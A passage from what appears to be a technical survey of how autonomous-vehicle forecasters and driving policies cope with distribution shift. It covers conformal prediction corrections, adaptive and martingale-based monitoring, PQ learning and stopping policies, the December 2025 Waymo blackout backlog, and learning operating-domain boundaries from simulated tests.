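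The two changes have different effects because a conformal threshold depends only on the distribution of the errors. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, but mirroring a scene does not change the distance between a predicted and an actual position. The forecaster also has no trained parameters that could fit one city better than another. A turn, however, violates the forecaster's only assumption. In either city, a car that travels at 5 metres per second and makes a right-angled turn with a radius of 10 metres ends up 31 metres from the predicted point.

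Learned forecasters may be less robust. Those that Malinin and colleagues trained in dry Moscow made larger errors in other cities and weather.

Coverage also falls when only some vehicles make a different manoeuvre. If 20% of the vehicles on a new route turn and the rest drive straight, the 20.3-metre radius covers about 85% of all the vehicles.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, while in a concept shift that relation changes. Long and colleagues call both of their shifts covariate shifts, but for turns this is right only if the turn is already visible in the two observed seconds. If a car drives straight up to a junction and turns after those two seconds, its observed path can be identical to that of a car that continues ahead, so the same input leads to a different outcome. The distinction matters because some repairs work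 only for covariate shifts.

### Reweighting the old data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the threshold by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. The weight $w(x)$ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common an input is in the new conditions as in the old ones. The new threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

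$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{n+1})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $s_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$ and $x_{n+1}$ is the new input. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration situations are on gentle roads and 100 are on bends, and the new route has equal shares of both. Each gentle-road situation gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each bend situation gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The bends then make up half the total weight, which matches their share of the new route.

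The weighted data are less informative than 1,000 equally weighted examples, because much of the total weight is on the 100 bends. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here gives 360.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. With a 90% target, an artificial shift in the inputs reduced average coverage to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

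The method requires that every kind of input in the new conditions can also occur in the old ones. If the calibration data contain no turns, for example, there are none to reweight. If the new conditions consist only of turns and the calibration data contain only five, the left side of the formula is at most 5/6, or 83%, so a 90% target gives an infinite radius. A finite radius at that target requires at least nine turns, the same minimum as for calibrating on turns alone.

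A developer can estimate the weights before the vehicle drives itself in the new conditions. This requires inputs recorded in those conditions, but not their outcomes. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, that input's weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage.

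However, one of the two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99. In driving, a probability near 1 may mean that the old data contain nothing like the new scene, and a cap would hide this. The classifier also cannot detect a concept shift, because it is not given the outcomes.

A developer who knows only the largest likelihood ratio can use a cruder method. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes it as a conservative baseline. If no input becomes more than four times as common, the miss rate can rise at most fourfold, so the developer divides the permitted miss rate by four. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the old data must then support a limit of 1.25%, which takes 239 examples without a miss, compared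 with 59 when there is no shift.

Rare groups can make the largest ratio misleading. Pournaderi gives the example of a group that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new population. Its ratio is about 21, and a bound based on this ratio effectively divides the calibration set's size by that number. For a 5% miss rate, Pournaderi's sharper analysis reduces the relevant variance by a factor of four, because missing everyone in the group would add only 1 percentage point to the miss rate. For the same reason, the guarantee gives the group little protection.

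### Total variation and coverage

Other methods allow any kind of shift up to a specified size. One measure of size is the total-variation distance, the smallest share of situations that would have to change to turn the old distribution into the new one. If situations of an unknown kind replace 4% of a vehicle's driving and the rest stays the same, the distance is at most 4%.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* shows that coverage falls by at most this distance, so a developer can offset the loss by raising the coverage target by the same amount. If the distance is 4%, a developer who wants 90% coverage calibrates for 94%. If it is 10%, the calibration target becomes 100% and the radius is infinite.

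This method could not have corrected for the shift from straight driving to turns. Coverage with the same radius fell by 23 percentage points, so the total-variation distance between the error distributions is at least 23%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on turns would therefore require an impossible calibration target of at least 113%.

The bound is also insensitive to where the errors change. Suppose that 5% of errors grow from 1 metre to 2 metres. The distance may be 5%, but a radius of 20 metres loses no coverage. If the same 5% grow from 19 to 21 metres, it loses all five points. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, make this objection and use a distance that takes account of how far the errors move. Their bound is

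$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \sqrt{2LW}$$

where $W$ is the average distance the errors have to move and $L$ is the highest density of the calibration errors. The bound can be very loose. If every error grows by 1 metre and the density is at most 5% per metre, coverage falls by at most 5 points, but the formula allows 32.

Estimating these distances requires outcomes from the new conditions, and total variation is impractical to estimate from samples alone. For classifiers, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* bounds the loss of coverage using inputs but not outcomes from the new conditions. A classifier computes a score for every possible label, so the unknown true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how much the distribution of scores can have changed. A developer could compute the bound from unlabelled camera images before deployment.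 However, the main version of the bound applies to the average loss over all coverage targets, so the loss at a 90% target could be larger. The method also does not carry over to predicting positions on a road, because the error has no upper limit.

### Adding metres and percentage points

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines both kinds of change. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the permitted shifts in two steps. First, every value may move by up to a fixed distance, called $\eta$ below. Then a share $\rho$ of the population may change in any way. For a distance error, the corrected radius is

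$$r = q_{1-\alpha+\rho} + \eta$$

where $q_{1-\alpha+\rho}$ is the calibration error at that percentile. A small correction for sample size raises the percentile slightly.

Setting $\rho = 0$ leaves only the extra distance, and the assumption becomes a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. When each error is a single number, this distance is the largest difference between their matching percentiles. Setting $\eta = 0$ instead leaves only the total-variation correction.

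Long and colleagues applied these corrections to the radius from straight driving. Some versions guarantee 90% coverage on average over calibration sets, while others give a PAC guarantee with 90% confidence and need an extra margin.

| Correction | Permitted shift | Coverage on turns | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Distance only, with confidence | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
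| Both, on average | 5 m and 5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Both, with confidence | 5 m and 5% | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

In the third row, raising the percentile from 90% to about 95% adds 5 metres to the radius, and $\eta$ adds another 5. Variants based on distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst distribution within a set, gave radii of 31.5 and 33.1 metres.

In the published errors, the 90th percentile alone rose by 9.5 metres, more than the 8-metre limit in the second row, so the assumption behind the guarantee was false. The method still reached its target because the margin for the calibration set had raised the radius from 20.3 to 23.1 metres. Without that margin, adding 8 metres would have given a radius of 28.3 metres, less than the 29.7 needed.

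A correction also becomes useless as $\rho$ approaches the permitted miss rate. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the average-case formula gives an infinite radius once $\rho$ exceeds 9.7%. For a 99% target, $\rho$ has to stay below 1%.

Long and colleagues found the same dependence on shift size in a test with corrupted photographs. Without a correction, coverage under added noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the heaviest. They chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ so that the average-case method reached 90% coverage at the mildest level, but these fixed allowances were too small for the heavier levels.

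The user has to supply $\eta$ and $\rho$, and Long and colleagues say that estimating them from data is an open problem. A developer with enough recorded turns to estimate them could calibrate on the turns instead. This would give a radius of about 29.7 metres, smaller than any of the corrected radii, and would need no assumption about the shift. The corrections are more useful when there are no recordings but engineers can use physical knowledge to bound the change, for example if they know how much an icy road can lengthen a car's stopping distance.

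### Estimating the shift with a generative model

*When Environments Shift* proposes a way to calibrate for conditions with few or no recordings. It assumes that the shift depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples, learns how the forecaster's errors vary with this quantity. The method then works as follows:

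1. Observe the current value, for example the traffic density.
2. Generate 500 to 1,000 artificial forecast errors for that value.
3. Compute a conformal threshold from them.
4. Enlarge the threshold to allow for the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.
5. Plan a path that stays outside the resulting regions.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because the guarantee holds only if the allowance is at least as large as the model's true error. If some recordings from the new conditions exist, the developer can compare them with the artificial errors. Otherwise, the developer pools recordings from the nearest known conditions. This assumes that the conditions in between resemble their neighbours, which may be wrong. In medium traffic, for example, drivers may change lanes more often than on an empty road or in a traffic jam.

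The paper also derives an allowance theoretically, based on how well the diffusion model predicts noise on held-out data. The derivation assumes that the model's output changes smoothly, and the paper estimates how smoothly from the largest rate of change among random pairs of points. Other pairs may have a higher rate, so the estimate is not a proven limit.

The theory bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the average squared movement, but the correction in the experiments requires a bound on the largest movement. If 1% of errors grow by 10 metres and the rest stay the same, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1 metre, while the largest movement is 10 metres. Adding 1 metre to the radius would then not guarantee coverage.

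The tests simulated a corridor with one vehicle and two other moving agents, in ten environments that differed in how far the agents moved sideways. The diffusion model was trained on five of these environments, and the vehicle identified each environment from the agents' average sideways speed. When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, both a threshold from the original environment and an uncorrected threshold from artificial data led to safety violations. With either the theoretical allowance or the one estimated from recordings, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect.

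These environments varied along a single scale, and the five unseen ones were next to training environments on that scale. A vehicle that measured only traffic density would not detect that the road had frozen. Speed is also a limitation, because generating the errors and planning took up to half a second, while the simulated vehicle's time step was an eighth of a second. The guarantee also assumes one fixed shift and does not cover changes that the vehicle's own behaviour causes.

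### Adjusting the error rate while driving

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 for data whose distribution keeps changing. The vehicle enlarges its prediction sets after every miss and shrinks them slightly after every success. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to compute the set at step $t$, the update is

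$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss. If it reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and always misses. These two limits keep $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since every miss and success changes $\alpha_t$ by a known amount, their running balance is also limited. After $T$ steps,

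$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. For a 10% target and a starting value of $\alpha_1$ = 10%, the table gives the bound and the longest run of misses that the update rule allows.

| Step size $\gamma$ | Bound after 1,000 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps | Longest run of misses |
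|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 1.8 points | 223 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 0.19 points | 23 |

With the smaller step size, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 28.1% after 1,000 steps and 11.8% after 10,000. This bound covers deviations in both directions. For excess misses alone, the same argument gives a tighter limit of 120 total misses in the first 1,000 steps and 1,020 in the first 10,000.

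However, all the misses can occur in the same fog bank. Suppose a vehicle makes 900 forecasts on a clear road without a miss. With $\gamma = 0.005$, $\alpha_t$ rises from 10% to 55%, and the disc radius shrinks to the 45th percentile of the calibration errors. The vehicle then enters fog, where its next 100 forecasts all miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls back to 10%. The miss rate over the 1,000 forecasts is exactly 10%, but in the fog it is 100%. At two forecasts per second, the fog lasts 50 seconds. If the pattern repeats ten times, the miss rate over all 10,000 forecasts is still exactly 10%.

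Driving on the easy road first makes the fog more dangerous, because the discs are smallest when the vehicle enters the fog. A larger step size shortens the run of misses but makes the sets unstable. With $\gamma = 0.05$, three misses in a row from the starting value make the radius infinite, and the vehicle has to abstain.

*When Environments Shift* criticises adaptive methods because a guarantee on the average over time does not ensure safety at each moment. These methods do not need the size of the shift as an input, but they detect it only from the vehicle's own misses, and with a delay. The outcome of a six-second forecast is known after six seconds, by which time a vehicle making two forecasts per second has made twelve more.

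### Testing whether exchangeability has failed

A conformal test martingale checks continuously whether new data are still exchangeable with the old. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced it in 2003. For each new forecast, the vehicle computes the share of errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new error. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

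The test is a bet that the shares are not uniform. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each forecast by a factor that averages 1 if the shares are uniform. If they are, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1% by Ville's inequality, however long the vehicle drives. A capital of 100 is therefore strong evidence that the data have changed.

For example, the factor could be 3 when the new error is among the largest tenth and 7/9 otherwise. The average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. After a change from straight driving to turns, about 33% of errors would be in the largest tenth. The capital would then grow by about 22% per forecast and reach 100 after roughly 24 forecasts, including about eight misses.

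This assumes that the test starts when the turns do. During normal driving, the capital shrinks by about 11% per forecast, so after 1,000 ordinary forecasts, detecting the turns would take about 600 more forecasts. A developer can restart the test at the beginning of each trip, but the 1% limit then applies to each trip separately, so one trip in 100 could have a false alarm. Repeated forecasts for the same car are not exchangeable, so they can also cause false alarms.

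The test detects a change but does not measure how much coverage has fallen, so it cannot supply $\eta$ or $\rho$. It can give a warning before any miss if it uses inputs, such as visibility or the rate at which other vehicles turn, instead of errors. But a change in the inputs need not affect coverage. A test that included which side of the road vehicles drive on would raise an alarm in Singapore, where the radius from Boston still works. A test on the errors would probably not raise an alarm there, but it would detect the turns only after several misses.

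## A driving policy that stops when conditions change

Before opening a service in a new city, a developer can usually collect unlabelled recordings of what the cars would see there. PQ learning, a theory from 2020, uses such recordings to decide which inputs a model should refuse. Unlike the robust conformal corrections in the previous section, it needs no limit on the size of the shift. A 2026 extension applies it to a driving policy that can stop partway through a trip.

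### Why no method is accurate on every input

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why a classifier cannot be accurate on every input when the new population can be anything. First, two classifiers can fit all the old data and still disagree on inputs unlike any in it, and the old labels cannot be used to determine which is right. For example, lung scans from before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, so a model trained on them has no examples of the disease. Second, the new population can consist only of inputs that were rare in the old data and that the classifier gets wrong. A detector that is wrong on one old image in 1,000 would be wrong every time in a population that contains only images of that kind.

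A model can be allowed to abstain in these cases. But a model that always abstains is useless even though it makes no errors, so the theory also has to limit how often the model abstains. It cannot set this limit on new inputs, because the model should abstain on all of them if they have nothing in common with the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore limit abstentions on the old population.

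The algorithm gets labelled examples from the old population $P$ and unlabelled examples from the new population $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs to accept. If $f(x)$ is the true label, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the result must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P}(x \notin S) + \mathbb{P}_{x\sim Q}(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

The true labelling rule $f$ has to be the same in both populations, so the guarantee covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

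The second term counts errors as a share of all new inputs, so it differs from the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs. If the limit is 1% and the model accepts only 2% of new inputs, half of the accepted ones could be wrong. The refusal rate on new inputs is at most the refusal rate on old inputs plus the total-variation distance between the two populations.

The unlabelled new inputs are essential because, if $S$ were fixed beforehand and included even one error, the new population could consist of that error alone. With a sample of the new inputs, an algorithm can detect that a once-rare kind of input has become common, and refuse it.

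### Refusing where classifiers that fit the old data disagree

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the old labelled data.
2. Among the other classifiers that agree with $h$ on all the old data, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most accepted new inputs.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
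4. Otherwise, stop.

Each round refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so for $\varepsilon$ = 5% there are at most 20 rounds.

The true rule $f$ also fits the old data, so it is among the classifiers considered in step 2. If $h$ accepted and misclassified more than 5% of the new inputs, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Refusals on the old population stay rare because the algorithm never refuses an old training example, and other inputs from that population come from the same source.

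Rejectron acts only when classifiers that fit the old data disagree on many new inputs at once. Refusing every input on which any two such classifiers disagree would be simpler, but Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can mean refusing everything, even without a shift. For almost any input, a flexible class contains two classifiers that fit the old data but disagree on that input.

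The guarantee needs a lot of data, and the amount depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a linear rule with nine inputs, $d$ is 10. The published formula then requires about 440,000 labelled old examples and as many unlabelled new ones to limit refusals to 5% and errors to 10% with 95% confidence. Halving both limits roughly quadruples both numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

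Kalai and Kanade get a better rate by charging a fixed cost $c$ for each refusal, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm chooses refusals that minimise the worst total loss over all classifiers that fit the old data. With $n$ examples of each kind, the expected loss is at most

$$c \cdot \text{(total-variation distance)} + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

For the same linear rule and 440,000 examples, the second term is 0.09%. If the loss counts a refusal as a tenth of an error and the distance is 10%, the expected loss is at most 1.1%. On average, the model therefore makes errors on at most 1.1% of the new inputs and refuses at most 11% of them.

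### From single inputs to a whole drive

A driving policy makes a sequence of decisions, and a wrong one can lead the car into situations absent from its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that encounters a blizzard. An ordinary policy may attempt a normal turn and crash, whereas the paper's policy should pull over first.

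If the developer applied Rejectron separately at each step and added up the failure probabilities, as in the union bound for motion planning, the required number of drives would be multiplied by the square of the number of steps. For a drive with 1,000 decisions, that is a factor of a million. SeqRejectron, the algorithm of Goel and colleagues, avoids this by certifying the drive up to the stop as a whole.

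It uses two sets of recordings. In the training environment, an expert's drives include both the states (what the car encountered) and the actions (such as steering and braking). In the new environment, the same expert's drives include only the states, as dashcam footage would. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Keep every policy in a given class that reproduces all the expert's recorded actions.
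2. Choose any one of these as the base policy $\pi_0$, which will drive the car.
3. From the others, choose a small set of validator policies $\Phi$. On nearly all the new recordings, some validator should disagree with $\pi_0$ no later than the expert would. Since the expert's actions there are unknown, the set has to pass this test against every policy kept in step 1.
4. On the road, follow $\pi_0$ and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

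In symbols, if $s_h$ is the state at step $h$, the car stops at

$$\tau = \min\{h : \pi(s_h) \ne \pi_0(s_h) \text{ for some } \pi \in \Phi\}$$

Here is an invented example with three policies, which differ only in how far before a bend they start to brake:

| Policy | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| A (base) | 30 m | 30 m |
| B | 30 m | 60 m |
| C | 30 m | 90 m |

All the labelled drives were on dry roads, so all three policies fit them. With C as the only validator, the car never stops on a dry road. On ice it stops 90 metres before the bend, where C would brake and A would not. This stop is just in time if the expert drives like C, 30 metres early if the expert drives like B, and unnecessary if the expert drives like A. If B were the only validator and the expert drove like C, the car would continue at full speed for 30 metres after the expert would have started braking.

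One validator is enough here because C always disagrees with A before B does. If B braked earlier than C before icy junctions, the set would need both.

The number of validators depends on the permitted failure rate, not on the length of the drive or the number of policies. This follows from a rank argument like the one behind conformal prediction. If we draw 21 policies at random from those that fit the data, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with $\pi_0$ on any given drive, so the chance that a particular one disagrees before the other 20 is at most 1/21. This argument extends, by a theorem from game theory, to a way of drawing sets of 20 validators that works, on average, against each policy, including the expert.

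### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theorem bounds two quantities. One is how often the car stops in the training environment. The other is its regret in the new environment, which is its expected cost before the stop minus the expert's cost under the same stopping rule. Let $m$ be the number of labelled drives, $n$ the number of unlabelled ones, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $C_{\max}$ the highest possible cost of a drive. Apart from a small computational error, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

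$$\text{stopping rate in training} \le \frac{Z}{m}$$

$$\text{regret in the new environment} \le C_{\max}\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right)$$

The developer chooses $\eta$. A smaller value lowers the first term of the regret but requires more validators, which raises $Z$:

$$Z = \left(\lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil \lceil 2/\eta \rceil + 1\right)\ln|\Pi| + \ln(5/\delta)$$

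Suppose the class has a billion policies, $\eta$ is 10%, $\delta$ is 5%, and there are 300,000 drives of each kind. The algorithm then uses up to 140 validators, in seven sets of 20. The car stops in at most 1% of training drives, and its regret is at most 17% of $C_{\max}$. If the only cost is a collision that ends the drive, the car's probability of colliding before it stops can be up to 17 percentage points higher than the expert's.

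A billion policies is also a tiny class, since a network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ policies. For a class that large, guaranteeing a stopping rate of 1% would take about 156 billion labelled drives. The theorem shows that stopping in time is possible in principle, but we can learn little from its numbers about a real driving network.

The theorem also assumes that policies always take the same action in the same state. For policies with some randomness, Goel and colleagues keep a running total, for each validator, of the differences between its action probabilities and those of the base policy. The policy stops when any total exceeds a budget. This version needs even more data as the permitted error shrinks.

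### What the theorem requires

The class must contain a policy that matches the expert. If every policy in the example braked 30 metres before a bend on ice, no validator would disagree, and the car would drive into the bend at full speed.

A weaker theorem covers an expert outside the policy class, but its bounds loosen quickly as the best policy in the class departs from the expert more often. If that policy departs from the expert at some point in 1% of drives, the bounds are 61% for the stopping rate and 58% of $C_{\max}$ for the regret, even with unlimited data and nearly the best settings. A learned policy is likely to depart from a human driver at some point in far more than 1% of long drives.

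Goel and colleagues acknowledge that expert recordings from the new environment may not exist before deployment. A developer could collect them by sending a car with a human driver, but that car would normally record steering and braking too, so the drives would be labelled. The method is more useful for footage from other people's cars, but those drivers differ from the expert in the training data, which weakens the guarantee just as an expert outside the class does.

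The regret includes only costs incurred before the car stops, so if the car stops in a tunnel and is hit from behind, the collision adds nothing to the regret. A second version of the guarantee lets the expert finish the drive and includes the cost of the whole drive, but it assumes that the expert can take over at any moment at no cost.

How often the car stops in the new environment has a bound only if the shift is limited:

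$$\text{stopping rate in the new environment} \le \frac{Z}{m} + d$$

where $d$ is now the total-variation distance between the expert's whole drives in the two environments. Whole drives differ more than single moments do. If each of 100 stretches of road has an independent 1% chance of showing something that never occurs in training, 63% of drives include at least one such stretch. In a city where every drive does, $d$ is 100% and the car may stop every time.

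### Tests in games and simulators

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method, to which the theorem does not apply, on a simulated pendulum, a simulated two-legged walker and three Atari games. They report no driving experiment. The base policy learned from 30 expert episodes in the original environment. In the new environment, for example, the pendulum was 40% heavier or the walker had 40% of its original motor torque. When the policy stopped, the expert took over.

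The table shows how far the method closed the performance gap between the base policy and the expert. The developers aimed to stop in at most 5% of original episodes.

| Task | Gap closed | Stops in the original environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walker | 51% | 1.6% |

The careful choice of validators clearly helped only with the pendulum. In the other four tasks, a random set of validators and a simple vote among all the candidates did about as well.

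The validators' ability to disagree with the base policy mattered more. For the walker, networks trained the same way as the base policy closed only 16% of the gap, while networks also trained to disagree with it on the new recordings closed 51%. Similar training seems to produce similar behaviour in unfamiliar states, which may also be why disagreement among five networks added so little in the Yandex benchmark.

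The method also failed when the warning came too late. It closed none of the walker's gap after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the later states looked like the original ones. A car that skids on one patch of ice and then returns to dry road could have the same problem.

### Refusing an input or refusing a city

PQ learning can reject individual inputs, much as a vehicle can abstain on individual frames. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies algorithms that accept or reject the whole new population, which is more like deciding whether to launch service in a new city. The algorithm gets the same data as in PQ learning. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the new population. It must accept if the new population is identical to the old one.

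One of their tests compares the two populations' averages of the input features and of the features' products, and rejects the new population if any average differs noticeably. But no two cities are identical, so a test could meet this definition by rejecting every new city. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the earlier tests can reject after a tiny shift. Their own tests also accept populations whose total-variation distance is at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$.

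Turning an algorithm that refuses single inputs into one that judges whole populations is easy. The developer runs it on the new inputs and rejects the population if it refuses too many of them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the surprising converse, that any whole-population test that works for every training population can be turned into a PQ learner:

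1. Run the test. If it accepts, accept every input and use its classifier.
2. If it rejects, it has told the two populations apart using a sample of, say, 1,000 new inputs. Replace these with old inputs one at a time. By the end the test accepts, so at least one replacement must raise the probability of acceptance by a thousandth or so of the total change.
3. That replacement gives a weak detector, which can tell a single new input from an old one slightly better than chance.
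4. Use the detector to split the inputs into groups, and repeat the test within each group.

Each group falls into one of three cases. If the test accepts the group, the model uses the classifier from that test. If almost all of the group's inputs are new, the model refuses them, which causes few refusals on the old population. If almost all are old, the model can give any label, because errors there affect few new inputs.

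A developer could therefore use the results of a test that rejects a city to find the parts that differ, and let the car operate in the rest. But the groups come from a chain of randomised detectors, so an inspector could not read them as a list of roads or weather conditions.

The equivalence also shows that the coarser decision is no easier to compute in general. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient whole-population test that works for every training population would solve a problem that researchers believe is intractable. Efficient algorithms exist for special cases. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends them to more kinds of classifiers, but only for training inputs with a mathematically simple distribution, such as random strings of bits, which excludes camera images.

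The two decisions also have different consequences. A company that rejects a city in advance loses business there, but a car that refuses an input is already in traffic when it does so.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

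Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

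That is an average of fewer than two long stops per car in 11 hours, but the company told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials said more than 60 cars had to be moved by hand.

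The requests came together because they had a common cause, as with the correlated failures of a warning system in a snowstorm. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 30 remote staff, and each request takes one staff member a minute to answer. If each car asks once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive per minute, and the staff can handle 30. If a power cut makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving, the staff can't keep up, and each car waits about 20 minutes for every six it drives.

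Bounds on refusals in the training environment would not have prevented this. A policy that stops in only 1% of ordinary drives can still stop in most drives during a power cut, and the theory assigns no penalty to those stops.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region can cross dark intersections without asking remote staff, which raises the acceptance rate during blackouts. It may also raise the error rate, depending on how often remote staff used to tell cars not to cross.

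Under Chow's rule, a car abstains when its confidence is below $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for abstaining. The penalty rises with the number of cars already waiting for help, so the threshold falls. If $c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.3, a car that needed 95% confidence to cross an intersection now needs only 70%. A company that does not want its cars to cross at such low confidence has to withdraw them from the area early, before the queue for help grows and while there is still room to park.

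## Learning the boundary of an operating domain from test results

A company can keep its cars out of a dangerous condition only if it can identify the condition before the trip. One way to find such conditions is to test the system many times, record where it fails, and draw a boundary around the conditions in which it works. The boundary can be as easy to read as any other entry in an operational design domain (ODD), such as "no driving on wet roads after dark". But if the developer chose the boundary because the tests inside it went well, those same tests are weak evidence that driving inside it is safe.

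### A decision tree from 500 simulated runs

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, demonstrate the method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller corrects the steering. A monitor predicts from quantities such as the weather and the time of day whether the aircraft is about to stray. If so, a safe controller takes over. The monitor is learned as follows:

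1. Describe the possible conditions as a probability distribution. Here the time varies from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline.
2. Simulate 500 runs and check whether the aircraft gets within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stays there.
3. Keep only the quantities that the aircraft could measure reliably in operation. This rules out the camera image, since the monitor is meant to check the network that reads it.
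4. Label each moment by what happens soon afterwards. It counts as safe if the aircraft meets the requirement in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps later. The gap leaves time to react.
5. Fit a decision tree to the labels, with weights that favour false alarms over missed dangers.

The first tree used the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, although an engineer listing difficult conditions would probably have started with rain. The aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors then. Alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud.

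Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. More runs would not have helped, because the tree had no input for skid marks. Torfah and colleagues added that input, and the new tree switched to the safe controller after ten time steps on skid marks. They show example runs in which the safe controller brings the aircraft back, but do not report how often the monitor missed dangers or raised false alarms.

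### One lucky pass in twenty

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate conditions, such as "light rain by day" and "dry motorway at night", and wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% in each. By the exact binomial bound, 299 independent runs in one condition without a failure are enough for 95% confidence in that condition, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%.

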